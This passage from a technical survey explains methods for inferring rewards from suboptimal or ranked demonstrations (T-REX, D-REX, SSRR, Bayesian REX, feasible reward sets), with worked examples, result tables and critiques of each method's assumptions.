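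R is the total predicted reward of a demonstration. The beginner's three pairs of attempts differ by 1, 1 and 2 meters. At w = 1, the model gives the ranking a probability of 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.881, or 47%. At w = −1, the probability is 0.9%. Any positive w has a lower loss than any negative one, so the learner sends the robot the full 10 meters, although no attempt went beyond 3.

This extrapolation depends on the assumed form of the reward, because a person who wants the robot to stop at 4 meters would give the same ranking.

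T-REX replaces w with a neural network that scores each state, then trains a policy on those scores by ordinary reinforcement learning. To get enough training data from a dozen or so demonstrations, it usually cuts out short pieces and gives each piece the rank of the demonstration it came from. Some of these rankings are wrong, since a good demonstration can contain a bad stretch.

### Beating the demonstrator

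Brown and colleagues first tested T-REX on three simulated robots meant to move forward as fast as possible. The demonstrators were partly trained programs, and the researchers ranked their attempts by the true reward. The table shows the distance each robot covered.

| Robot and demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
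| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

In Ant, the learned reward matched the true reward less closely, and T-REX performed far worse than the best demonstration when it learned from the better set.

On Atari video games, with 12 demonstrations from partly trained programs and the score hidden, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games. In Breakout it scored 221 against 32. The exception was Hero, a maze game, where it scored 0 against 13,235. The results with novice human players were more mixed:

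| Game | Best human demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 875 | 6,869 |
| Space Invaders | 470 | 1,092 |
| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 20,000 |
| Ms Pacman | 1,360 | 551 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 0 |

The last two games require a player to find a way through a maze while balancing several objectives.

Each Atari score comes from the best of three training runs, which a user who doesn't know the true reward couldn't identify. A high score also doesn't prove that the learned reward is accurate. With the program's demonstrations of Q*bert, the predicted rewards tracked the true scores poorly. T-REX still scored 32,346 against 800 because the policy found a repeatable way to make an enemy jump off the edge.

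### Mistakes in the ranking

Brown and colleagues tested how many ranking mistakes T-REX tolerates by repeatedly swapping neighbors in the Hopper ranking. Performance did not drop much until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. These swaps mostly misorder demonstrations of similar quality, which is the kind of mistake a Boltzmann model predicts. Ranking a very bad attempt above a very good one would distort the learned reward more, unless the learner used one of the robust losses for corrupted labels.

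They also paid crowd workers to compare videos of the Atari demonstrations. They collected six judgments per pair, kept the most common answer, and dropped ties and pairs that left most workers unsure. The answers agreed with the true scores on 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

Label accuracy did not reliably predict how well T-REX performed. In Beam Rider, only 63% of the labels were correct, but T-REX scored slightly higher with them than with a perfect ranking. In Pong, 80% were correct, but T-REX scored lower than the best demonstration. In Enduro, which had the least accurate labels, it scored almost nothing, compared with 587 under a perfect ranking. With more than 50 pairs per game, scattered mistakes can partly cancel out, but a mistake that most workers share would not.

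Sometimes nobody has to rank the demonstrations. When the researchers ordered the robot demonstrations by when the learning program had produced them, T-REX did about as well on most sets as with the true ranking. This ordering assumes that the demonstrator improves over time.

### Making a ranking out of noise

D-REX, which Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) introduced in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, needs neither a ranker nor an improving demonstrator:

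1. It trains a network to imitate the demonstrations. This network is the *clone*.
2. It runs the clone at several noise levels. At level ε, the clone picks a random action with probability ε at each step.
3. It ranks every attempt with less noise above every attempt with more.
4. It passes this ranking to T-REX.

The method works only if noise makes the clone worse. Brown and colleagues support this with a calculation that assumes one best action in every state. If there are n actions and the clone picks the best one with probability q, the share of wrong actions at noise level ε is

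(1 − q) · (1 − ε) + ε · (n − 1)/n

This share rises with ε only if q is greater than 1/n, so the clone must do better than chance. The table shows the share for six actions.

| Noise level ε | Clone is right 50% of the time | Clone is right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 87% |
| 1 | 83% | 83% |

Noise improves the second clone's performance, so D-REX would rank its attempts in reverse. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad and leaves out how one mistake leads to another. A further result accounts for these chains, but it shows only that an upper limit on the clone's loss rises with noise, which doesn't prove that the loss itself rises. In nine simulated tasks, performance did fall almost steadily as noise increased.

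A separate theorem states when a learned reward is certain to produce a policy that beats the demonstrator:

best possible return − demonstrator's return > d + 2e / (1 − γ)

Here e is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and d measures how far the learned policy's behavior is from the best policy's. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per state adds 2 to the right-hand side. The condition makes a bad demonstrator easier to beat than a good one. Nobody can check it without knowing the true reward. It applies to any learned reward, whether or not the reward was learned from rankings.

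Rankings help by reducing e. Under simplifying assumptions, each random comparison with a correct label rules out half of the remaining wrong rewards, so seven comparisons rule out about 99% of them. But the comparisons in D-REX aren't random, because they all come from adding noise to the same cloned policy.

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks: two simulated robots and every Atari game below except Pong. The demonstrators were again partly trained programs, and the scores come from the best of three runs. The last column shows the scores of a program that received a reward of 1 for every step it survived.

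| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | Reward for survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

In Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, the survival reward alone was enough to beat the best demonstration, so these games are poor tests of whether D-REX learned the demonstrator's goal. Enduro and Seaquest are better tests, because a player can survive in them indefinitely by doing nothing.

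### How fast noise ruins performance

D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) object that levels of 0%, 1% and 100% give the same ranking as 0%, 50% and 100%. They prove that if the returns of the best and worst attempts are fixed, the loss is lowest when the middle attempt's return is exactly halfway between them. The proof assumes that each return can vary independently, but a network that scores states is more constrained, because an attempt with 1% noise passes through nearly the same states as one with none. Still, the loss itself contains no information about how far apart the attempts' returns should be.

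Their method, SSRR, estimates those distances. It first infers a rough reward and a policy from the demonstrations by adversarial IRL, which trains a policy until a second network struggles to tell it from the demonstrator. It then adds noise to the policy, scores the results with the rough reward, and fits an S-shaped curve to the scores:

σ(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀

η is the noise level, and the other four letters are numbers that the method fits. Finally, SSRR trains a new reward whose total for each attempt matches the curve. To make the rough reward reliable for clumsy behavior too, a variant called Noisy-AIRL adds noise during the first step.

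Chen and colleagues found the S shape by adding noise to well-trained policies in ten games and robot tasks and measuring the true reward. The curve explained 99.6% of the variation on average, compared with 81% for the equal spacing they attribute to D-REX. In practice, SSRR must fit the curve using a mediocre policy and an estimated reward.

The next table shows the correlation between learned and true rewards. It separates the effect of the training attempts from that of the method.

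| Robot | D-REX, cloned attempts | SSRR, cloned attempts | D-REX, Noisy-AIRL attempts | SSRR, Noisy-AIRL attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Hopper | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Ant | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.97 |

In Hopper, nearly all of the improvement came from better attempts, while in Ant it required both the new attempts and the curve. Policies trained on SSRR's rewards earned about three times as much true reward as the average demonstration, and those trained on D-REX's earned about one and a half times as much. For both methods, the researchers picked the most accurate of five learned rewards, which again requires knowing the true reward.

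They also guided a real robot arm through five weak topspin shots in table tennis. The successful shots from SSRR's learned policy were 32% faster than the demonstrations and had 14% more downward acceleration, which they used to measure topspin.

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) identified two weaknesses of random noise in a follow-up paper, *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*. Its harm depends on whether it occurs at a crucial moment, and it produces only some kinds of bad behavior. Degrading the behavior systematically gave rewards at least as accurate as those from random noise.

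### How confident a ranking should make the learner

T-REX, D-REX and SSRR don't provide a posterior. Bayesian REX, from Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, does. It uses the T-REX formula with an explicit β as its likelihood:

P(ranking | r) = Π exp(β · R(better)) / (exp(β · R(better)) + exp(β · R(worse)))

Computing this takes no planning, whereas ordinary Bayesian IRL has to solve the task again for every candidate reward. The method first trains a network to summarize each game screen in 64 numbers and then infers only the weights on those numbers. A laptop can draw 100,000 rewards from the posterior in about five minutes, while ordinary Bayesian IRL would need more than ten hours to draw one for an Atari game.

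On 6-by-6 grids, where both methods are practical, Bayesian REX learned as much from ten random walks ranked by their true reward as Bayesian IRL did from ten optimal demonstrations. With only two demonstrations, Bayesian REX did far worse, because two ranked walks give only one comparison.

The posterior can show that a policy is exploiting an error in the reward. Brown and colleagues computed each policy's expected return under every reward sampled from the posterior, and used the 5th percentile as a cautious estimate. In Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing had an average predicted return of 102.5, higher than any of four policies that played the game. But its 5th percentile was −1,557, while the other four policies all had positive 5th percentiles.

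The same check failed at first in Breakout:

| Policy | True score | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest real player | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Trained on the most probable reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 |

The cautious estimate rated the best policy poorly and rated doing nothing above a weak but genuine attempt to play. The best policy scored 401, whereas no demonstration had scored more than 32, so the ranking couldn't show whether such play was good. After the researchers added one run of the best policy and one of doing nothing to the ranking, the 5th percentiles changed to 289.1 for the best policy and −13.5 for doing nothing.

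These estimates depend on β, which the researchers set by hand to 1 for the Atari games and 50 for the grids. The weights in the Atari tests have a fixed length, so they can't grow or shrink to make up for a wrong β. Suppose only two rewards remain plausible. Doing nothing earns 100 under the first and loses 1,000 under the second. The two rewards disagree about which demonstration is better in ten pairs, each by a gap of 0.2, and the ranking matches the first reward every time. With equal priors, the second reward has a probability of 12% at β = 1 and 4.7% at β = 1.5. The 5th percentile therefore rises from −1,000 to 100, and the warning disappears.

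The likelihood also treats every pair as separate evidence, although the 66 pairs from 12 ranked demonstrations all come from a single list. In the walking example, three separate comparisons give odds of 55 to 1 for w = 1 over w = −1. If the beginner had instead picked the best attempt and then the better of the other two, with the same Boltzmann noise, the odds would be 20 to 1. Brown and colleagues state that their bounds are safe only if the preferences are accurate, the 64 numbers capture what matters and the sampling works well.

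### The noise model that remains

The T-REX loss is the Boltzmann model for a choice between two demonstrations, with β fixed at 1. A wrong β does no harm if the reward can take any scale and the learner uses it only to rank policies. But the Atari versions of T-REX and D-REX pass every reward through a sigmoid, which maps it to between 0 and 1, before training the policy. If two states have rewards of 1 and 3, the sigmoid turns these into 0.73 and 0.95, a difference of 30%. If a wrong β triples the rewards first, they become 0.95 and nearly 1, a difference of 5%, so training pushes the policy less strongly toward the better state.

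T-REX makes no assumption about how well the demonstrator performs, but it does assume that the ranker errs at random and mostly between similar attempts. If the beginner ranks the robot's attempts by how smooth they look, T-REX learns a reward for smoothness. In most of the experiments the ranking came from the true reward, so they didn't test the assumption about the ranker's errors.

D-REX again depends on an assumption about the demonstrator. The commuter's app wrongly reports on half of all mornings that the river road is closed, so the commuter takes the highway on 63.4% of mornings. Suppose the clone copies these proportions, and D-REX compares it with a fully random driver who takes each road half the time. D-REX labels the clone's trips as better, although the random driver more often takes the river road, which the commuter prefers. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest when the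 highway is worth log(0.634/0.366), or 0.55, more than the river road, the same difference that the Boltzmann learner inferred from this commuter.

The match arises because, for a single repeated choice, telling the clone from a random driver means learning how much more often than chance the clone takes each road, and the Boltzmann learner uses the same frequencies. Adding intermediate noise levels changes the size of the inferred preference but not its direction.

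A correct ranking does not guarantee a correct reward either. Suppose there are six actions, of which only the first has any value. The demonstrator takes the first action 20% of the time and the second 30% of the time, and divides the rest equally among the other four. Noise makes this demonstrator worse, since a random agent takes the first action only 17% of the time, so D-REX correctly ranks the demonstrator above the random agent on average. It still infers that the second action is worth 0.41 more than the first. Only a ranker who could tell these two actions apart would correct this.

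### Rewarding the wrong feature

Rankings can also mislead because good attempts differ from bad ones in more than one way. If the robot's three attempts lasted 10, 20 and 30 seconds, the ranking fits both a reward for distance and a reward for time. A policy trained on the time reward could stand still for as long as possible.

This happened in the experiments. In Pong, the reward T-REX learned favored long games that neither side clearly won. With D-REX, the learned reward often gave a small bonus for staying alive, and the trained program sometimes sat at the start screen collecting it. Brown and colleagues fixed this by adding attempts in which the player does nothing and ranking them last. They acknowledge that this builds in some knowledge of the games, and that doing nothing may be best in very risky situations.

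In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that irrelevant features, noise in the stated preferences and missing information about the state could all worsen reward misidentification. Training on a misidentified reward tended to push the policy into unfamiliar situations, where the predicted reward was high and the true reward low.

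### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Some newer methods keep the original loss. *TROFI* (2025) uses it unchanged to add rewards to a fixed collection of recorded behavior. *SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) applies it to capture-the-flag between teams of boats, ranking attempts by how much noise was added, as in D-REX. The method drops any pair in which the noisier attempt had the better score or outcome. This removes many of the wrong labels that D-REX's assumption can cause, but it requires a known score, which D-REX was designed to do without.

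SPLASH also compares whole games instead of short pieces. D-REX always takes the piece from the better attempt at the same point as the piece from the worse one, or later, which trains the network to predict that reward rises with time. That suits games of steady progress but not games in which a team can fall behind. In simulation, SPLASH's predicted returns were much closer to the true ones than D-REX's, and its reward fell when the other team scored. Crowley and colleagues then played three games of capture-the-flag with real boats on the Charles River in Boston, and their team won one, lost one and tied one. The team followed the cloned policy, not one trained on the learned reward, so the games don't test the reward.

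*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) rejects D-REX's assumption that performance falls steadily as noise increases, arguing that this may not hold in complex tasks. It also argues that D-REX treats all demonstrations as equally skilled, whereas its method infers different levels of expertise from the data. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) studies competent people who can't physically show the best behavior, for instance because of the controls. It describes T-REX, D-REX and SSRR as methods that recover near-optimal behavior already present in the data. That description doesn't fit T-REX, whose Hopper went four times as far as the best demonstration.

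*Supervised Reward Inference* doesn't need rankings, because it learns the link between behavior and reward from examples that pair the two. It inferred where to put an object from gestures that reached toward the goal without moving anything. Policies trained on its inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for policies trained on the true reward and zero or less for every imitation method. It can fail when the behavior doesn't identify the goal, and someone has to supply the paired examples.

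Kim and colleagues, who study IRL without an optimal demonstrator, point out that ranking methods need strict preferences, so these methods can't use two demonstrators who are equally good overall but specialize in different tasks. Their own method keeps every reward compatible with declared limits on each demonstrator's error. They prove that a ranking method's error can stay above some fixed size on data for which their method's error is as small as one likes. A ranking doesn't include limits on error, because it gives the order of the demonstrators but not how far each fell short of the best.

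## Bounding the demonstrator's error without a noise distribution

A learner doesn't need a noise model if it knows a limit on how much the demonstrator loses by acting imperfectly. It keeps every reward under which the loss from the observed behavior stays within that limit. If the limit is correct, the true reward is always among them, whether the demonstrator's errors are random or systematic. But the remaining rewards often imply different best actions, and choosing one of them requires another assumption.

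### Every reward that fits the bound

The *feasible reward set* contains every reward under which the observed behavior meets a stated condition. In the strictest version, the behavior must be optimal. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, also define a version for imperfect demonstrators, whose loss must lie in a known range. If the range runs from zero to ε, a reward r belongs to the set when

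best possible return under r − demonstrator's return under r ≤ ε

Suppose a commuter takes the highway, and the learner assumes that this choice loses at most 1 unit of reward. The learner then keeps every reward function under which the river road is at most 1 better than the highway. In the table, the river road's advantage can be anywhere from −5 to 5, and the true advantage is 1.

| Assumed largest loss | Advantages of the river road that remain | Is the truth among them? |
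|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 to 0 | no |
| 0.5 | −5 to 0.5 | no |
| 1 | −5 to 1 | yes |
| 3 | −5 to 3 | yes |
| 5 | −5 to 5 | yes, but the choice has ruled out nothing |

The learner cannot tell from the data that a bound of 0.5 is too small. A reward that makes all options equal satisfies every bound, so the set of possible rewards never becomes empty unless the learner excludes equal-value rewards for another reason.

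Unlike a posterior, the feasible set doesn't assign a probability to each advantage in the table, so the learner can't call an advantage of 1 more or less likely than one of −5. But repetition can't make the learner overconfident. Even if a faulty app sends the commuter to the highway every morning, the feasible set with a bound of 1 is the same after 1,000 trips as after one, and it still contains the true advantage.

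### Bounding each choice or the average

The bound can apply to each choice or to a policy's average loss, and the difference matters when large mistakes are rare. Someone with a 5% lapse rate picks the worse of two options about 2.5% of the time. If each mistake loses 10, the average loss is 0.25. A bound of 1 on each choice would exclude the true reward after the first mistake, while a bound of 1 on the average loss would not. The papers discussed below bound a policy's expected loss.

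A bound on the average loss also works for the commuter whose app gives a false report on a random half of mornings. This commuter takes the highway on 63.4% of mornings although the river road is better by 1, so the average loss is 0.634. If the learner is given this figure as the bound, it can infer that the river road's advantage is between −1.73 and 1. Unlike the Boltzmann learner's interval, this range contains the true advantage, but it leaves open which road is better. Even specifying that the loss is exactly 0.634 would leave both ends of the range possible, because an advantage of 1 gives a loss of 0.634 × 1 and an advantage of −1.73 gives an equal loss of 0.366 × 1.73.

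### Adding weaker demonstrators to an optimal one

In *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) imagine a racing company with data from professionals, test drivers and young talents. They assume that one demonstrator is optimal and that the learner knows a limit ξ on the value each of the others loses from any starting state.

In the paper's simplest example, two actions are each worth between 0 and 1. The optimal demonstrator takes the first action, so it must be worth at least as much as the second. A weaker demonstrator takes the second and loses at most 0.5, so the first can be worth at most 0.5 more. This limit removes a quarter of the reward pairs still possible after the optimal demonstration. A limit of 0.1 would remove 81% of them.

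The weaker demonstrator doesn't show which action is best, but it does show that the other action can't be very bad. Poiani and colleagues extend this to sequences of decisions. If the optimal demonstrator never takes action a in state s, the loss from taking it there is at most

min( ξ / (visits × P(a | s)), 1/(1 − γ) )

P(a | s) is how often the weaker demonstrator takes the action in that state, and "visits" is the expected discounted number of times it visits that state, from the starting state that makes this number largest. The second term is the largest loss possible when rewards lie between 0 and 1, which is 10 at γ = 0.9. With ξ = 0.5 and one visit, the limit is 0.5 for an action that the weaker demonstrator always takes, 5 for one it takes 10% of the time, and still 10 for one it never takes. A demonstrator who behaves exactly like the optimal one therefore adds no information.

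Poiani and colleagues illustrated this on a forest-management problem with ten states and two actions. The weaker demonstrators were unfinished policies from a planning algorithm. For many actions the limit on the loss fell well below 10, but the researchers calculated each ξ from the true reward, which a real learner doesn't know.

### Where a bound could come from

Poiani and colleagues also give three formulas for ξ that don't require the reward. In the table, D is the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, at the state or action where that sum is largest.

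| What the designer knows about the weaker demonstrator | Formula for ξ | Example at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| plans optimally with another discount factor γ′ | 2·\|γ − γ′\| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)) | 10 if γ′ = 0.8 |
| plans optimally with wrong beliefs about where actions lead | 2γD / (1 − γ)² | 10.8 if a probability is off by 3 percentage points |
| follows a policy close to the optimal one | D / (1 − γ) | 1 if 5% of actions differ |

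The first two formulas are valid, but in these examples they rule out nothing, because no policy can lose more than 10.

The third formula gives a bound that is too small. Suppose a driver earns 1 for every step on the track and has a 5% chance at each step of leaving it for good. This driver loses 3.1 compared with one who never leaves, but the formula puts the maximum loss at 1. A valid formula is D / (2(1 − γ)²), which gives a bound of 5. A learner that used the published formula could exclude the true reward.

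### Learning without any optimal demonstrator

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim and colleagues allow every demonstrator to be imperfect. Each has a declared limit on its average loss, and the learner keeps the rewards that satisfy all the limits. Rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1 over all state-action pairs, which fixes their scale. The theorems assume that no limit is small enough to exclude a reward the learner should recover.

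The learner doesn't need to compare each demonstrator with every possible policy. It looks for numbers v(s) that satisfy

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ · E[v(s′)] for every state and action

Any such v is at least as high as the best achievable value. A reward therefore passes if, for some such v, the value at the start exceeds each demonstrator's return by no more than the declared limit. All these conditions are linear, so a standard solver can search over r and v together.

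Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of possible rewards. It shrinks the set exactly when the new demonstrator's loss under some remaining reward exceeds that demonstrator's limit. Kim and colleagues show that this is guaranteed if the limit is below α/n, where n is the number of state-action pairs already observed and α is the share of the new demonstrator's time spent on other pairs. If n is 100 and α is one half, any limit below 0.005 is enough.

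Two further theorems bound how much the truly optimal policy can lose under any reward left in the set. One requires some mixture of the demonstrators to behave almost optimally and to have small declared limits. The other needs no near-optimal behavior, but for every wrong reward, under which the optimal policy loses more than δ, it requires a demonstrator that meets two conditions. Under some correct reward, the demonstrator must lose at least ε − δ, almost its whole declared limit of ε. Switching from that reward to the wrong one must also widen the optimal policy's lead over the demonstrator. The demonstrator then loses more than δ + (ε − δ) = ε under the wrong reward, so the learner discards that reward. This theorem therefore needs declared limits close to the actual losses.

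Kim and colleagues also discuss exact recovery, but this is impossible unless at least one demonstrator's limit is zero, which makes that demonstrator optimal. Suppose a candidate reward values two options at 0.45 and 0.55. Either choice loses at most 0.1, so no number of demonstrators with limits of 0.1 can rule this reward out, even if the first option is really the better one.

The limits protect the learner from a misguided majority. Suppose one demonstrator takes the better of two options 99% of the time and has a limit of 0.01, while ten others always take the worse one and have limits of 1. A Boltzmann learner that uses β = 1 for everyone infers the strongest possible preference for the worse option. The feasible set allows the worse option an advantage of at most about 0.01, because the ten loose limits rule out nothing. Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough bad demonstrators,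 a Boltzmann learner fails this way whatever positive β it assigns to each group. But a Boltzmann learner could also ignore the bad demonstrators, by setting their β to zero, if it were told which ones they were.

### Portals and tool calls

Kim and colleagues tested their method on 20-by-20 grids with 20 portals that lead to another cell. A demonstrator who doesn't know about a portal plans as if it weren't there, which is a systematic error. The table shows how much the optimal policy loses under the inferred reward, so lower is better.

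| Demonstrators | Feasible set | Maximum entropy IRL |
|---|---|---|
| One, who knows one portal (first test) | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| Twenty, who know 1, 2, … 20 portals | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| One, who knows one portal (second test) | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| Twenty, who each know a different portal | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The last row is the most informative, because 19 of the 20 demonstrators make the same mistake at every portal and the feasible-set method still combined what each of them knew. However, the comparison puts maximum entropy IRL at a disadvantage. It used β = 1 throughout and fixed the reward's scale, so the scale couldn't adjust to compensate for a wrong β.

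In a second experiment, a language model learned to score answers that solve arithmetic problems by calling five tools. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use one tool and wrote a placeholder for the others. The feasible-set method ranked a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool in 64% of cases with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32%, worse than guessing. Both experiments set every declared limit to 0.1, so neither shows what happens when the limits are wrong.

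### How much data the set requires

Weaker demonstrators narrow the set but don't make it cheaper to learn. Poiani and colleagues proved that in the worst case, the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to

S · A · (S + log(1/p)) / (e² · (1 − γ)²)

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, e is the acceptable error in the set, and p is the acceptable chance of failure. Each query returns a next state and one action from every demonstrator. For the forest problem, with e and p both 0.1, the formula gives about 2.5 million, ignoring a constant factor. Weaker demonstrators can increase this number if they rarely take some actions.

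In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) estimate the set of rewards from recorded paths instead of queries. If the recordings cover the relevant situations well enough, the demonstrator's loss under any reward in the estimated set shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of paths. This guarantees that the rewards fit the demonstrator, but they may still be far from the true reward.

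Learning the set is still impractical for large problems. Lazzati and colleagues proved that it can require at least one observation of the demonstrator for every state, even when rewards and transitions have a simple linear structure. For Pittsburgh's road network, that would be more than 300,000 observations. Lazzati and colleagues instead propose testing one reward at a time and recording how much the demonstrator loses under it.

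This also makes the boundary of the feasible set less abrupt. Suppose someone eats a muffin when cake and soup are also available. If the cake is worth 1, the choice loses 0.01 when the muffin is worth 0.99 and 1 when the muffin is worth 0. A feasible set with a bound of zero excludes both rewards, although the first comes much closer to explaining the choice. But a small loss does not imply a high probability, since the choice also loses nothing under a reward that values all three foods equally.

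### Choosing one reward from the set

A learner usually has to choose one reward before it can act. Kim and colleagues choose the one under which the demonstrators outperform a poor *baseline policy* by the most. In the tool-call experiment, the baseline wrote the placeholder for every call. The demonstrators' mistakes matched the baseline's behavior, so the comparison favored the calls the demonstrators got right.

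Like D-REX, the rule treats whatever the demonstrators do more often than the baseline as good, so it too infers the wrong reward from the commuter with the unreliable app. The set found earlier contains the true reward, but with a random driver as the baseline, the rule selects a highway advantage of 1.73, the value in the set farthest from the true one.

Another option is to average the rewards in the set, which requires a prior probability distribution over them. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) derives such averages. For an optimal demonstrator and one choice of prior, the average reward is 1 for the demonstrator's action in each visited state and 0 for every other action there. In unvisited states, all actions get the same reward. A program that maximizes this reward copies the demonstrator in visited states.

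In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the set. They propose choosing the policy whose worst loss over the whole set is smallest. For the commuter, always taking the river road could lose 1.73 per trip, and always taking the highway could lose 1. The safest policy takes the river road on 36.6% of mornings, which limits the average loss to 0.634. The commuter already chooses the roads with these frequencies and has this average loss, so the cautious learner reproduces the effect of the faulty app. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that even the smallest worst-case loss may be too large to accept, and that the learner then needs more feedback or must settle for a weaker guarantee.

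More trips by the same commuter would not narrow the set. A second commuter with the same preferences and no app would take the river road 73.1% of the time, with an average loss of 0.269. If the learner also knew that average loss, the possible advantages of the river road would shrink to between −0.37 and 1, and the cautious learner would copy the second commuter instead.
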